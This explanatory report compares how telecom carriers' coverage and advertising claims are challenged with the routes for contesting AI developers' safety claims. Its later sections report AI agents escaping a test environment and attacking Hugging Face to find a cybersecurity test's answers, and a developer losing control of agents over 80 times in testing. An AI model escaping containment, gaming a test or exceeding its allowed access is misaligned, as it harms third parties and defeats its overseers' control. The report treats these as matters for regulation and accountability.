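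The specifications don't fully explain the failure. AT&T's map shrank by 19% under the new rules and showed realistic-looking gaps between masts, while Verizon's and US Cellular's maps barely changed. FCC engineers thought AT&T's map was probably more realistic and asked why other carriers hadn't produced similar ones. But the agents never tested AT&T's coverage, and T-Mobile's map, which shrank by about as much as AT&T's, did no better than Verizon's in the drive tests.

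Carriers also had an incentive to overstate their coverage. Claiming a square kept subsidised competitors out of it, and a carrier that lost a challenge would normally lose only that square. FCC staff pointed out that carriers monitor their networks closely and should have known about places with no connection at all, but did not find that any carrier had exaggerated on purpose. Carriers also took different positions on the challenge rules, which doesn't suggest a common plan. Verizon opposed the rural carriers' appeal over the testing rules, while AT&T and US Cellular supported the larger circles that made challenges easier.

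The challenge process was the main reason the errors were so hard to correct, though it didn't cause them. The FCC designed it to settle disputes over maps that were mostly right. Removing one square of the map at a time works if there are a few mistakes near the edges, but when mistakes are widespread, challengers run out of time and money long before they find most of them.

### Why the FCC took no action

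Verizon said it had followed the rules and had used more than 2,500 separately calibrated models for different markets. It also argued that tests from a moving car would show worse results than its maps predicted, because its model assumed a stationary phone outdoors. That is a fair point about the drive tests, but in the FCC's stationary tests, with the phone outside the car, Verizon still reached 5 Mbps only 68.5% of the time. T-Mobile rejected an accusation that it had mapped service that wasn't yet working in January 2018, citing the construction notices it had to file for its licences.

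The legal question was mostly about the uplink, the signal a phone sends back to the mast. A phone can't download anything without an uplink, so a model without one may show coverage where there is none. US Cellular had calculated its uplink and found that it reached farther than the download signal, so leaving it off the map made no difference. Verizon hadn't included an uplink, and argued that the FCC's rules didn't allow it to. FCC staff rejected this reading because the rules required carriers to treat anything unspecified as they would in their normal business.

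Staff nevertheless recommended no penalty. Verizon estimated that its uplink was fast enough everywhere on its map, and staff couldn't show that the omission had made the map much less accurate. The map was also similar to Verizon's earlier filings, and staff found no evidence that the company's model was clearly unreasonable.

This is defensible on the narrow question of the uplink, but it shows how weak the carriers' obligation was in practice. An engineer could honestly certify that a company had run its model as instructed, even if the resulting map was wrong for miles at a time. The outcome looks lenient because the same staff report states that carriers are legally responsible for accurate maps.

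Staff recommended that the FCC end the challenge process, warn carriers about the penalties for false filings and require them to support future maps with speed tests. The FCC has since replaced its mapping rules. *VT Telecommunications Plan* (Thompson, 2025) reports that mobile download speeds in Vermont rose sixfold between 2018 and 2025, but coverage barely expanded.

### Predictions about AI safety

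A developer's claim that its new model will behave safely is a prediction, much like a coverage map. The developer tests the model in a limited set of situations, makes assumptions about its users and safeguards, and infers how the model will behave in all other situations. The claim then stands until outsiders, who have less access to the model, disprove it.

An outsider who gets around one safeguard is in roughly the same position as Vermont when it found one map square without service. The developer can fix that fault and leave its general claim unchanged. Many such findings would be good evidence that the developer's method is unreliable, just as the challengers' tests were good evidence against the method behind the maps. But they wouldn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

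Outsiders checking claims about AI have one advantage over Vermont, because they can run thousands of tests on a released model without fieldwork. But Vermont had advantages they lack. It could see the carriers' confidential maps and knew the main assumptions behind them. The maps also gave a numerical prediction, so a success rate of 62.3% where the FCC expected at least 80% was clear evidence of error. A developer that calls a risk "low" without defining the word gives outsiders nothing comparable to test.

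The FCC staff's main remedy, checking predictions against measurements, could work for common AI failures. Before release, a developer could predict how often its model will take actions the user hasn't authorised. It could then publish the rate it finds in a random sample of real use. This wouldn't directly test a claim about catastrophes, but if a developer's predictions about common failures were repeatedly too optimistic, there would be less reason to trust its predictions about rare ones.

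## How rivals and the public challenge telecom claims

Ryan Grewell runs a small wireless internet company in Ohio. Some of his customers noticed that a new federal map showed fibre service at their homes from a competitor, Jefferson County Cable, although they couldn't get it, and Grewell challenged the map. In January 2023 an executive at the competitor, apparently mistaking Grewell for a resident, admitted in an email to him that the company didn't serve the address. The company had claimed to serve it so that the government wouldn't subsidise anyone else there, according to the technology site Ars Technica.

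Most companies don't confess, so a challenge usually depends on the procedure: who may file, what evidence opens a case, when the burden of proof moves to the company that made the claim, what it can offer in rebuttal, how long it has to reply, and who decides. The main American procedures differ on nearly all of these. (BEAD is a federal grant programme for broadband.)

| | Who may file | What opens a case | Who must then prove the point | Time to reply | Who decides |
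|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC map, home broadband | Anyone | Evidence about one address | The provider | 60 days | The FCC, if the two sides can't agree |
| FCC map, mobile | Anyone | A pattern of failed speed tests in a small area | The carrier | 60 days | The FCC |
| BEAD model process | Local and tribal governments, nonprofits, internet providers | Evidence about one address, or about six to challenge a whole area | The provider | 30 days | The state |
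| NAD | Competitors, consumers, public interest groups | A complaint about a national advertisement | The advertiser | 15 business days | NAD, then an appeal panel |
| Lanham Act lawsuit | Businesses that the advertisement harms | A complaint in court | The challenger | Usually 21 days | A judge or jury |

### Home broadband on the FCC's map

Grewell used a procedure that Congress had ordered in the Broadband DATA Act. The Act became law in March 2020, a few months after FCC staff recommended abandoning the Mobility Fund challenges. It led to the Broadband Data Collection, in which companies report twice a year which individual homes and businesses they can serve. The FCC's older data had counted a whole census block as served if a company could reach a single home in it.

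A company may list an address only if it already provides service there or could connect the address within ten business days of a request without charging more than its standard installation fee. A resident can easily test the claim by asking for service and keeping the reply.

The challenger picks a reason from a list, such as the company refusing to connect the home or asking for an extra construction fee, and attaches evidence. If the company accepts the challenge, it has 30 days to correct the map. If it denies the challenge, it must provide evidence that it serves or could serve the address, and the two sides then have 60 days to settle the matter. After that, the FCC decides. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2021, the company must show that its claim is more likely true than not. A company that doesn't reply in time loses the challenge automatically.

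This procedure doesn't help with disputes about speed. The map records the speeds companies advertise at each address, so a customer who pays for 100 Mbps and gets 30 can't use a speed test to correct the map.

Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, wrote in May 2023 that challengers had disputed service at more than four million locations in the map's first six months. That was about 3.5% of the map's locations. The parties or the FCC had already resolved over three-quarters of the disputes, and most of those had led to a change in the map. This is a much better record than the Mobility Fund's, but it doesn't measure the map's overall accuracy, because challengers picked addresses they already doubted.

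### Mobile challenges

The Broadband DATA Act also set a stricter standard for mobile maps. At the edge of a cell tower's range, a phone must now have a 90% chance of getting the stated speed when the network is at half its capacity. The Mobility Fund had required only an 80% chance with the network at 30% of capacity.

Challengers no longer have to buy a phone and a plan from every carrier. Anyone can run the FCC's free app outdoors or in a car, and the FCC pools everyone's tests from the past year. It sorts them into hexagons of about 0.7 square kilometres, each made up of seven smaller ones. Under the technical rules it adopted in 2022, the tests in a hexagon become a formal challenge if they meet three conditions:

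- **Area:** at least four of the seven smaller hexagons contain two or more tests, including a failure.
- **Time:** at least two of the failures happened at times of day four or more hours apart.
- **Number:** at least five tests failed, if there were 20 or fewer. With more tests, a minimum share must fail, which drops in steps from 24% to 16%.

A test fails if either the download or the upload is slower than the carrier's map says it should be.

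The required number of failures follows from the 90% standard. If a carrier's map is exactly right, each test has a 10% chance of failing, and 20 independent tests will include five or more failures only about 4% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of meeting the number condition for less accurate maps:

| True success rate in the hexagon | With 20 tests | With 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
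| 90% (the map is right) | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
| 70% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99% |

A badly wrong map is therefore easy to challenge, while a challenge to an accurate one is fairly unlikely to succeed. Twenty tests will often fail to expose a network that works only 80% of the time. The real chances of a successful challenge are somewhat lower than the table shows, because the tests must also meet the conditions on area and time. Testers who deliberately visit the worst spots could raise those chances.

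These rules fix several faults of the Mobility Fund. Successful tests now count in the carrier's favour from the start. Failures logged every second during one drive can't create a challenge alone, because tests must also fail at another time of day. The FCC also relaxes the area condition where no road reaches enough of the smaller hexagons, so challengers don't have to test off-road.

To keep the area on its map, the carrier can submit detailed records of its masts and equipment, or its own outdoor tests, which must meet similar conditions but show that the service works. It can also argue that a failed test came during a temporary outage or from a customer whose plan limits the speed. Verizon and T-Mobile argued about tests from customers on such plans in 2017, when neither company had a formal way to remove them from the data.

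Tests that people run indoors go into a separate pool of crowdsourced data. A carrier doesn't have to answer each of these reports, but the FCC looks for clusters and can then open an inquiry and demand evidence from the carrier. This is a sensible use of a biased sample, which can show investigators where to look even if it can't settle a dispute.

### Six homes and a whole neighbourhood

The federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme provides $42.45 billion for places without adequate broadband. To decide which addresses qualified, states started from the FCC's map, then ran their own challenge processes. Many used a model written by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency in charge of BEAD. Unlike the FCC's process, the model accepted speed tests from homes, but residents had to persuade a local government, a nonprofit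 or an internet provider to file the challenge for them.

The most useful new rule in the model was the area challenge. If challengers disputed six or more addresses in one census block group (a neighbourhood of roughly 600 to 3,000 people), the provider had to prove its claim for every address it said it served there. The six disputes had to involve the same provider, the same technology and the same kind of complaint, so three slow connections and three refusals to connect wouldn't be enough.

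Suppose a cable company claims to serve 300 homes in a block group, and a county collects emails showing that the company refused to connect five of those homes. The company has to defend its claim for those five. If the county finds a sixth, the company has to defend its claim for all 300, for instance with network diagrams or customer records. If it doesn't reply, its claim fails for all 300.

If the complaint is about speed, the company can test a random sample of at least 10% of its customers in the area. With 120 customers, that means 12 homes. At least 80% of them, or ten homes, must get 80% of the required speed, or 80 Mbps for downloads and 16 Mbps for uploads.

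Six bad addresses out of 300 could all be on one lane that the cable never reached, and the company could be right about the other 98% of homes. The rule allows for this by requiring the company to produce evidence instead of immediately finding against it. This takes an honest company little effort, because it already has the records. If the company is wrong about half the homes, the county needs to find only 6 of the 150 errors, whereas under the Mobility Fund's approach it would have had to find all of them.

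The six-address threshold is fairly arbitrary. Six addresses are a much larger share of a small neighbourhood than of a large one, and in a remote area with few homes, challengers may be unable to find six. A percentage with a minimum number would be fairer, though harder to explain to a county official who has a month to collect evidence.

In June 2025 NTIA changed the programme's rules and told states to reconsider places served by wireless providers that use unlicensed airwaves, whose service had not previously counted as adequate. States had to notify these providers, which then had seven days to say they would prove their service was adequate. If a provider did not respond, its addresses remained eligible for grants. This again put the burden of proof on the company claiming to provide service, though seven days is very little time for a small company.

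### NAD's procedure for competitors

Maps and grants concern specific places. Carriers that dispute each other's slogans usually start with the National Advertising Division (NAD), which also monitors advertising and opens some cases itself.

The competitor pays a fee and files a complaint. The advertiser must then show that it had a reasonable basis for the claim. If the advertiser does so, the competitor can still win with stronger evidence, such as a better test of the same thing. Advertisers can show NAD their trade secrets while giving the competitor only a summary, which matters when the evidence is a carrier's own network data. NAD then publishes a summary of its recommendations and says whether the advertiser has agreed to follow them.

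Simple disputes over a single issue can go through a faster track called SWIFT. T-Mobile used it to challenge Verizon's offer of four lines at $25 each, arguing that the advertisements didn't make clear that the price would rise to $30 after 36 months. T-Mobile lost, according to BBB National Programs' *In Fast-Track SWIFT Challenge, National Advertising Division Finds Verizon Wireless Pricing Disclosures* (2026). Some advertisers withdraw a claim before there is a decision. BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Challenge, Verizon Voluntarily Discontinues “Free Google Pixel 10* (2025) reports that Verizon dropped a claim about a free Google phone in October 2025 after AT&T complained that only customers on one plan could get it.

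An advertiser that loses can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), but a losing challenger needs permission to appeal. Neither NAD nor NARB can force anyone to comply, but both can refer an advertiser to the FTC for refusing.

Verizon's complaint about T-Mobile's promise of 20% savings shows how long a challenge can take. NAD announced on May 19, 2025 that T-Mobile's disclosures were inadequate, and NARB largely agreed that summer. On January 22, 2026, NARB found that T-Mobile had failed to comply (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026)). NARB wanted to refer the case to the FTC, but T-Mobile gained more time by saying it had new evidence of compliance, according to PhoneArena's *Dispute between Verizon and T-Mobile reaches a fever pitch*. By then T-Mobile had started promising savings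 of more than $1,000 a year instead.

Eight months passed between NAD's announcement and the finding that T-Mobile had not complied. When Verizon sued over the new campaign, it got an injunction in 54 days. Courts won't always be that fast, but an advertiser that knows how to use NAD's appeals and compliance reviews can finish a seasonal campaign before the NAD process ends.

### AT&T's dispute with NAD

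On October 23, 2025, AT&T launched a television campaign that called T-Mobile the "most challenged for deceptive ads". AT&T added in its press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile 16 times in four years to correct its marketing. The next day NAD told AT&T to withdraw the campaign by that evening, because companies that take part in its proceedings agree not to use its decisions to promote themselves. NAD also criticised AT&T publicly, and several television networks stopped running the commercial.

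AT&T sued BBB National Programs on October 30. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the company argued that the commercial never mentioned NAD, that NAD's rules covered only the parties to a particular case, and that AT&T had signed no contract to obey them. It also argued that a court order against accurate statements about public decisions would violate the First Amendment. Much of the complaint attacked NAD as slow, easily manipulated and unwilling to refer T-Mobile to the FTC.

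NAD's rule had a good reason behind it, since companies would have much less reason to take part, or to accept a recommendation quietly, if competitors could advertise every loss. But AT&T reasonably objected that it looks odd for a body meant to inform consumers to try to stop a company from repeating its published findings.

AT&T does list 16 decisions, but the count is weaker evidence against T-Mobile than it seems. In each of two pairs, both decisions dealt with the same T-Mobile claim, challenged by different companies. At least four of the 16 found some of T-Mobile's claims supported, according to their titles. "Most challenged" is even weaker evidence because it counts complaints, and AT&T could raise T-Mobile's total by filing more.

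The dispute ended without a ruling. BBB National Programs withdrew its letter and its objection to the commercial on December 18, and AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025). T-Mobile's spokesperson called this "sad for our industry" and accused AT&T of burying a small nonprofit in expensive litigation. T-Mobile is not a neutral observer, but AT&T did get what it wanted by suing, and no one has settled whether NAD's rules bind the companies that use it.

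The lawsuit had already done some harm, because T-Mobile cited it as the reason for staying out of the 5G capacity case. T-Mobile said it couldn't be sure that AT&T would keep T-Mobile's information confidential if AT&T wasn't bound by NAD's rules. The concern was convenient for T-Mobile but not unreasonable.

The carriers have kept using NAD anyway. In January 2026, NAD published a decision in another of AT&T's challenges. It found some of T-Mobile's statements about price increases supported but recommended changes to other claims, including claims about satellite coverage. T-Mobile said it would appeal (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain T-Mobile Claims Supported, Recommends Modifications to Others* (2026)).

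### The lawsuits of 2026

Verizon's suit over the $1,000 savings claim produced the clearest ruling of the year. T-Mobile had countersued at the end of February over Verizon's "Better Deal" campaign, which invited customers to bring in a competitor's bill and switch. Claims Journal's *T-Mobile Countersues Verizon Wireless Over Alleged False Ad Promises* (2026) describes billboards showing George Washington, Abraham Lincoln and Benjamin Franklin gaping at the offer. T-Mobile called the promise a ruse, saying Verizon could not offer comparable plans at lower prices.

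T-Mobile also argued that Verizon shouldn't get an injunction because Verizon had advertised in much the same way. The judge disagreed, partly because Verizon had taken down its own comparison with competitors before suing. Even if Verizon hadn't, the judge wrote, it would be "better to remedy one wrong than to leave two wrongs at large", according to *Court enjoins T-Mobile's "Save over $1000" campaign for comparing apples to oranges*. T-Mobile could pursue its complaint about "Better Deal" in its countersuit.

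But no court decided that complaint. By September 14, Neenan reported, Verizon and T-Mobile had agreed to drop the case. The court had granted the injunction because it thought Verizon would probably win, and a preliminary injunction normally lapses when the case ends. The public therefore has a judge's calculation of what T-Mobile's offer was worth, but no comparable finding about Verizon's.

AT&T was in litigation with T-Mobile in Texas over similar issues. *AT&T Claims T-Mobile Uses Deceptive Advertising, As Legal Fight Continues* (Lee, 2026) reports that in February AT&T revised an existing complaint to accuse T-Mobile of deceptive advertising for its "Switching Made Easy" campaign. In August AT&T brought false advertising claims against T-Mobile, and T-Mobile countersued in September. T-Mobile's lawyer argued that if its practices were misleading, AT&T's advertising was "equally false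 and misleading". This argument may be a good legal tactic, but it gives customers no reason to believe either company.

On August 28 AT&T also sued Charter, a cable company that sells internet under the Spectrum brand, over the phrase "Fiber-Powered Internet". In most of Charter's network, fibre runs only as far as a neighbourhood node, and copper cable covers the last stretch to the house. Charter says this on its website and in small print during some commercials. AT&T's *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* (2026) lists 15 television commercials that used the phrase in less than a year, and argues that none of them disclosed the difference clearly. In November AT&T sued Comcast, another cable company, over "fiber-powered" advertising too (Krishnan (2026), in *AT&T Sues Comcast Over 'Fiber-Powered' Ads*).

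AT&T has a decent argument. The phrase is literally true of much of the network, but customers could easily take it to mean fibre all the way to the house, which usually offers faster uploads and shorter delays. If AT&T can't persuade the court that the phrase is literally false, it will probably need a survey to show that customers misunderstand it. AT&T also wants to keep the word "fiber" for itself, since it sells fibre connections that run all the way to the home.

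### What rivals are good and bad at

Competitors are good at investigating advertising claims because they understand the technology, see the advertisements on the first day and lose money if the claims persuade customers. In February 2026 NAD considered a table on T-Mobile's website that listed in-flight Wi-Fi as "included" for its own customers and as costing Verizon's customers $147 a month. Verizon checked that figure, which few passengers would have done, and NAD recommended that T-Mobile change or drop the claim, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Modify or Discontinue In-Flight Wi-Fi Claims* (2026).

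Competitors challenge the claims that draw customers away from them, which may not be the claims that harm customers most. Of the 16 decisions in AT&T's list, six concerned the speed or reliability of T-Mobile's service. The last of those six came in April 2023, in a case brought by T-Mobile's competitors. The seven decisions after that concerned prices, phone offers and, in one case, televised baseball. The list leaves out cases that T-Mobile won, and the shift may only reflect T-Mobile advertising its prices more. Still, a misleading price is easy to prove and easy for a rival to use in its own advertising, while testing a reliability claim takes months. A claim that a rural customer can call an ambulance might deserve more attention than either.

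Rivals also settle their disputes. In 2009 AT&T sued Verizon over commercials that compared the two companies' 3G coverage maps, and within weeks both companies had dropped their lawsuits. MacRumors' *AT&T and Verizon Drop Lawsuits Over Ad Campaigns* (2009) reports that many people saw the fight as a waste of money that gave both companies bad publicity. Verizon and the cable company Cablevision later settled a dispute that included claims about Wi-Fi speed, saying publicly only that they had resolved it "to both parties' satisfaction" (Next TV's *Cablevision, Verizon End Ad Dispute*). A settlement can stop a bad advertisement sooner than a trial would, but without a finding, customers don't learn whether the claims were misleading and other companies have no rule to follow.

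Claims that every company makes are the hardest to challenge under this system. A carrier that attacks an industry habit risks a countersuit over its own advertisements, as AT&T found in September. Customers can't sue in the carrier's place, because courts allow only businesses with a commercial injury to sue under the Lanham Act. A person who thinks both Verizon's and T-Mobile's savings claims were misleading would have to complain to NAD or a regulator, or sue under a state consumer law. The FCC's map is open to more challengers, since any resident can dispute what a company says about their address, even if every company in town has exaggerated in the same way.

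## Who can contest AI developers' claims

According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company told investigators in California that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Someone who relied on OpenAI's public statements couldn't have known about the others. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI deceived anyone, since a company might reasonably publish only its more serious incidents.

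Competitors do most of the checking in telecom. In AI, governments, nonprofits and employees have so far done more of it than competitors have, and they differ greatly in what information they can access.

| Route | Who can start it | Evidence they can reach | Must the developer answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | The FTC | Internal records and testimony | Yes |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general | Internal records, by subpoena or in court | Yes |
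| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Published safety documents, incident reports and subpoenaed records | Yes |
| Public complaint | Anyone | Mostly what the developer has published | No |
| Outside evaluation | Usually the developer, by invitation | Whatever the developer shows the evaluator | No |
| Employee report | Employees | What they see at work | Sometimes |

### The FTC's investigation

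Anyone can complain to the FTC about a company, but only the agency can decide whether to investigate. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The investigation began before the incident that most people now associate with it. In July, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

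On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers records of security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. These details come from an unnamed source, but an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas themselves, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

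Asking for marketing materials and incident records together makes sense because the FTC can then compare them. If a company advertised in May that it tested its models in sealed environments, the FTC can check what its engineers knew about those environments at the time. The reasonable-basis rule is supposed to work this way, and no outsider could make the same comparison. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, but it can't ignore one, because the FTC can ask a court to enforce it.

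The FTC generally keeps what it collects in an investigation confidential unless it brings a case, and it can end the investigation without bringing one. A customer who wants to know whether OpenAI's safety claims were true may therefore learn nothing for years.

The FTC's willingness to act also depends on who runs it. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake product reviews. He thought the FTC was stretching its powers and might discourage innovation. After he became chair, the FTC cancelled the order. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that by September 2026 Ferguson was arguing that existing law makes companies responsible for what their agents do. The two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, while OpenAI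 ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Still, a developer would find it hard to predict from this record what the FTC will pursue next.

#### The FTC and METR

Capelouto and Gold also report that the investigation covers METR, the nonprofit that evaluates models for developers including Anthropic. It isn't clear whether the FTC suspects METR of wrongdoing or only wants evidence that METR holds. Curi's source said the agency would send demands to outside AI organisations later, which would fit either explanation.

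By treating METR as a witness, the FTC could obtain evidence that a developer had refused to publish. But evaluators depend on developers' cooperation, and developers might share less if they expected the FTC to collect the files. A 50-page demand would also be much more expensive for a small nonprofit to answer than for OpenAI. The FTC could reduce both problems by asking the developer for the records first.

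### Lawsuits by the states

On October 14, the same day as the FTC's demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety by June, according to Fortune (2026). Florida had sued earlier that month, and its Department of Legal Affairs blamed OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" for harms that included suicides and mass shootings.

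Arkansas's complaint names eight OpenAI companies. Its main allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that it had encouraged self-harm, fed delusions, given bad medical advice and helped people plan violence (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The complaint also cites the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has protections for different ages and that the company would keep improving them. It said it was reviewing other cases of misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). It also called for rules for the whole industry instead of one company.

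The Associated Press notes that everything in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended. The new version's safety matters more for future claims than for past ones. If OpenAI told parents in 2025 that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, a better product in August 2026 doesn't make that statement true.

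Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. That would put the burden of proof on OpenAI for its conduct as well as its claims. A court could find that OpenAI had misled customers and still refuse to grant that remedy.

#### California's complaint

California sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's statements about how it tests models. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and ran experiments in secure environments that they couldn't escape. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escapes for weeks before the July attack, broke its internal policies, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging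 Face told it.

These are process claims, so records should settle many of the questions. For example, investigators can find out whether anyone was monitoring the test environment on a given day. Arkansas will find it harder to prove that ChatGPT was not "safe", because that word could cover almost anything the chatbot does. So California's case looks stronger on this point, although its allegations are unproven too.

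California's experience also shows that a legal duty to answer can produce little at first. The state served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later. According to the state, OpenAI had supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of all its known incidents. This is only the state's side, and companies often negotiate over subpoenas for months. But OpenAI did tell the state the total number of incidents, more than 80, which is more than it had told the public.

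OpenAI's account of the attack also contains an implied claim. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but many readers would have understood that nobody's customer data was affected.

No court appears to have decided yet whether any of OpenAI's safety statements were misleading.

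California has another power that would suit disputes like this. Under its advertising law, the attorney general and certain other officials can require a company, by written request, to provide the facts behind an advertising claim, which is close to the FTC's rule. A state appeals court held in 2003 that private plaintiffs can't use this power, so a customer who sues must prove that the claim was false or misleading.

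### SB 53 and its good-faith exception

California also has a law specifically for claims about AI safety, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the leading companies.

SB 53 forbids these developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model evading human control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety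 framework, follow it, and avoid false or misleading statements about whether they have followed it.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". If nobody tested whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an employee's claim that it couldn't probably wasn't reasonable, even if the employee sincerely believed it. The exception would protect a developer that ran good tests and later turned out to be wrong. It would probably also excuse a slip like the mismatched risk ratings in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.

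SB 53 is weaker than a substantiation rule. Suppose a developer calls its risk "low" without assessing it, and the risk really is low. The FTC could act because the developer had no reasonable basis for the claim. Under SB 53, the state would first have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. It could argue that "low" implied an assessment, but the developer's lack of evidence would matter only if that argument succeeded. Rogers would have had similar protection in Canada if the law had prohibited only false claims, because nobody proved that Chatr dropped more calls.

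SB 53 also doesn't say who must prove that a statement was reasonable, so the courts will have to decide. If the developer has the burden of proof, it will have to produce its tests, but if the state has the burden, the developer again benefits from unclear evidence. Placing the burden on the developer seems the better reading, because the developer has the evidence and is relying on the exception.

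Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A member of the public can report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency services office but has no right to an answer. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted version for five years.

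The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53, possibly because both are broader. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it would take some argument to connect it to SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action over the same attack, accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying that its agents acted autonomously. The case is about hacking, not what OpenAI told the public.

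#### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "High". The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

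OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that had strong cybersecurity abilities and could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this model could do.

SB 53's publication rules helped The Midas Project make its case, which compared two published documents, the framework and the model's system card. But the group couldn't see OpenAI's records or make the company explain itself further, and no public ruling appears to have followed. OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence. The FTC holds advertisers responsible for ambiguous wording, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would encourage developers to write them more clearly.

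### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's SB 53, relying on published safety frameworks and leaving lawsuits to the state's attorney general. The main differences are that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and that New York is setting up an office to oversee developers. A regulator with its own staff may notice a misleading statement before it becomes a scandal. Neither law lets a competitor or customer sue a developer over a false safety statement.

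The European Union's AI Act focuses more on what companies tell regulators. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies that give it misleading information. Of the bodies discussed here, the Commission has the clearest power to repeat a developer's safety tests without permission.

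Businesses that build products on a developer's model can formally complain to the Commission. They are well placed to do so because they use the model every day and may discover that it behaves differently from what its documentation describes. But they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

An older EU law, the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, is closer to a substantiation rule for consumer advertising. Under it, national courts or regulators can require a company to provide evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The directive would cover a chatbot advertisement aimed at the public, but is less likely to cover a risk report written for governments.

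### Competitors

AI developers could challenge each other before NAD or sue under the Lanham Act, as phone companies do. They compete just as fiercely but seem to have made little use of either option so far, possibly because a developer that attacked a competitor's benchmark table would invite scrutiny of its own.

NAD has reviewed AI claims anyway. In 2025, as part of its routine monitoring, it reviewed Microsoft's advertising for its assistant Copilot. Microsoft had said that 67% to 75% of users reported being more productive after several weeks. NAD found that the study measured whether people felt more productive, which doesn't show that they got more work done, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. NAD handles this kind of problem well because it can compare the study with the advertisement without running any tests. It would find a dispute over whether Astra is the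 "most aligned" model much harder to settle.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An invited evaluator can sometimes see more than a competitor or a watchdog group. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

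METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which rated misalignment risk as low, and concluded that the report had understated this acceleration. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before has less time to find problems in each one, so the finding affects how much weight the company's other safety claims deserve.

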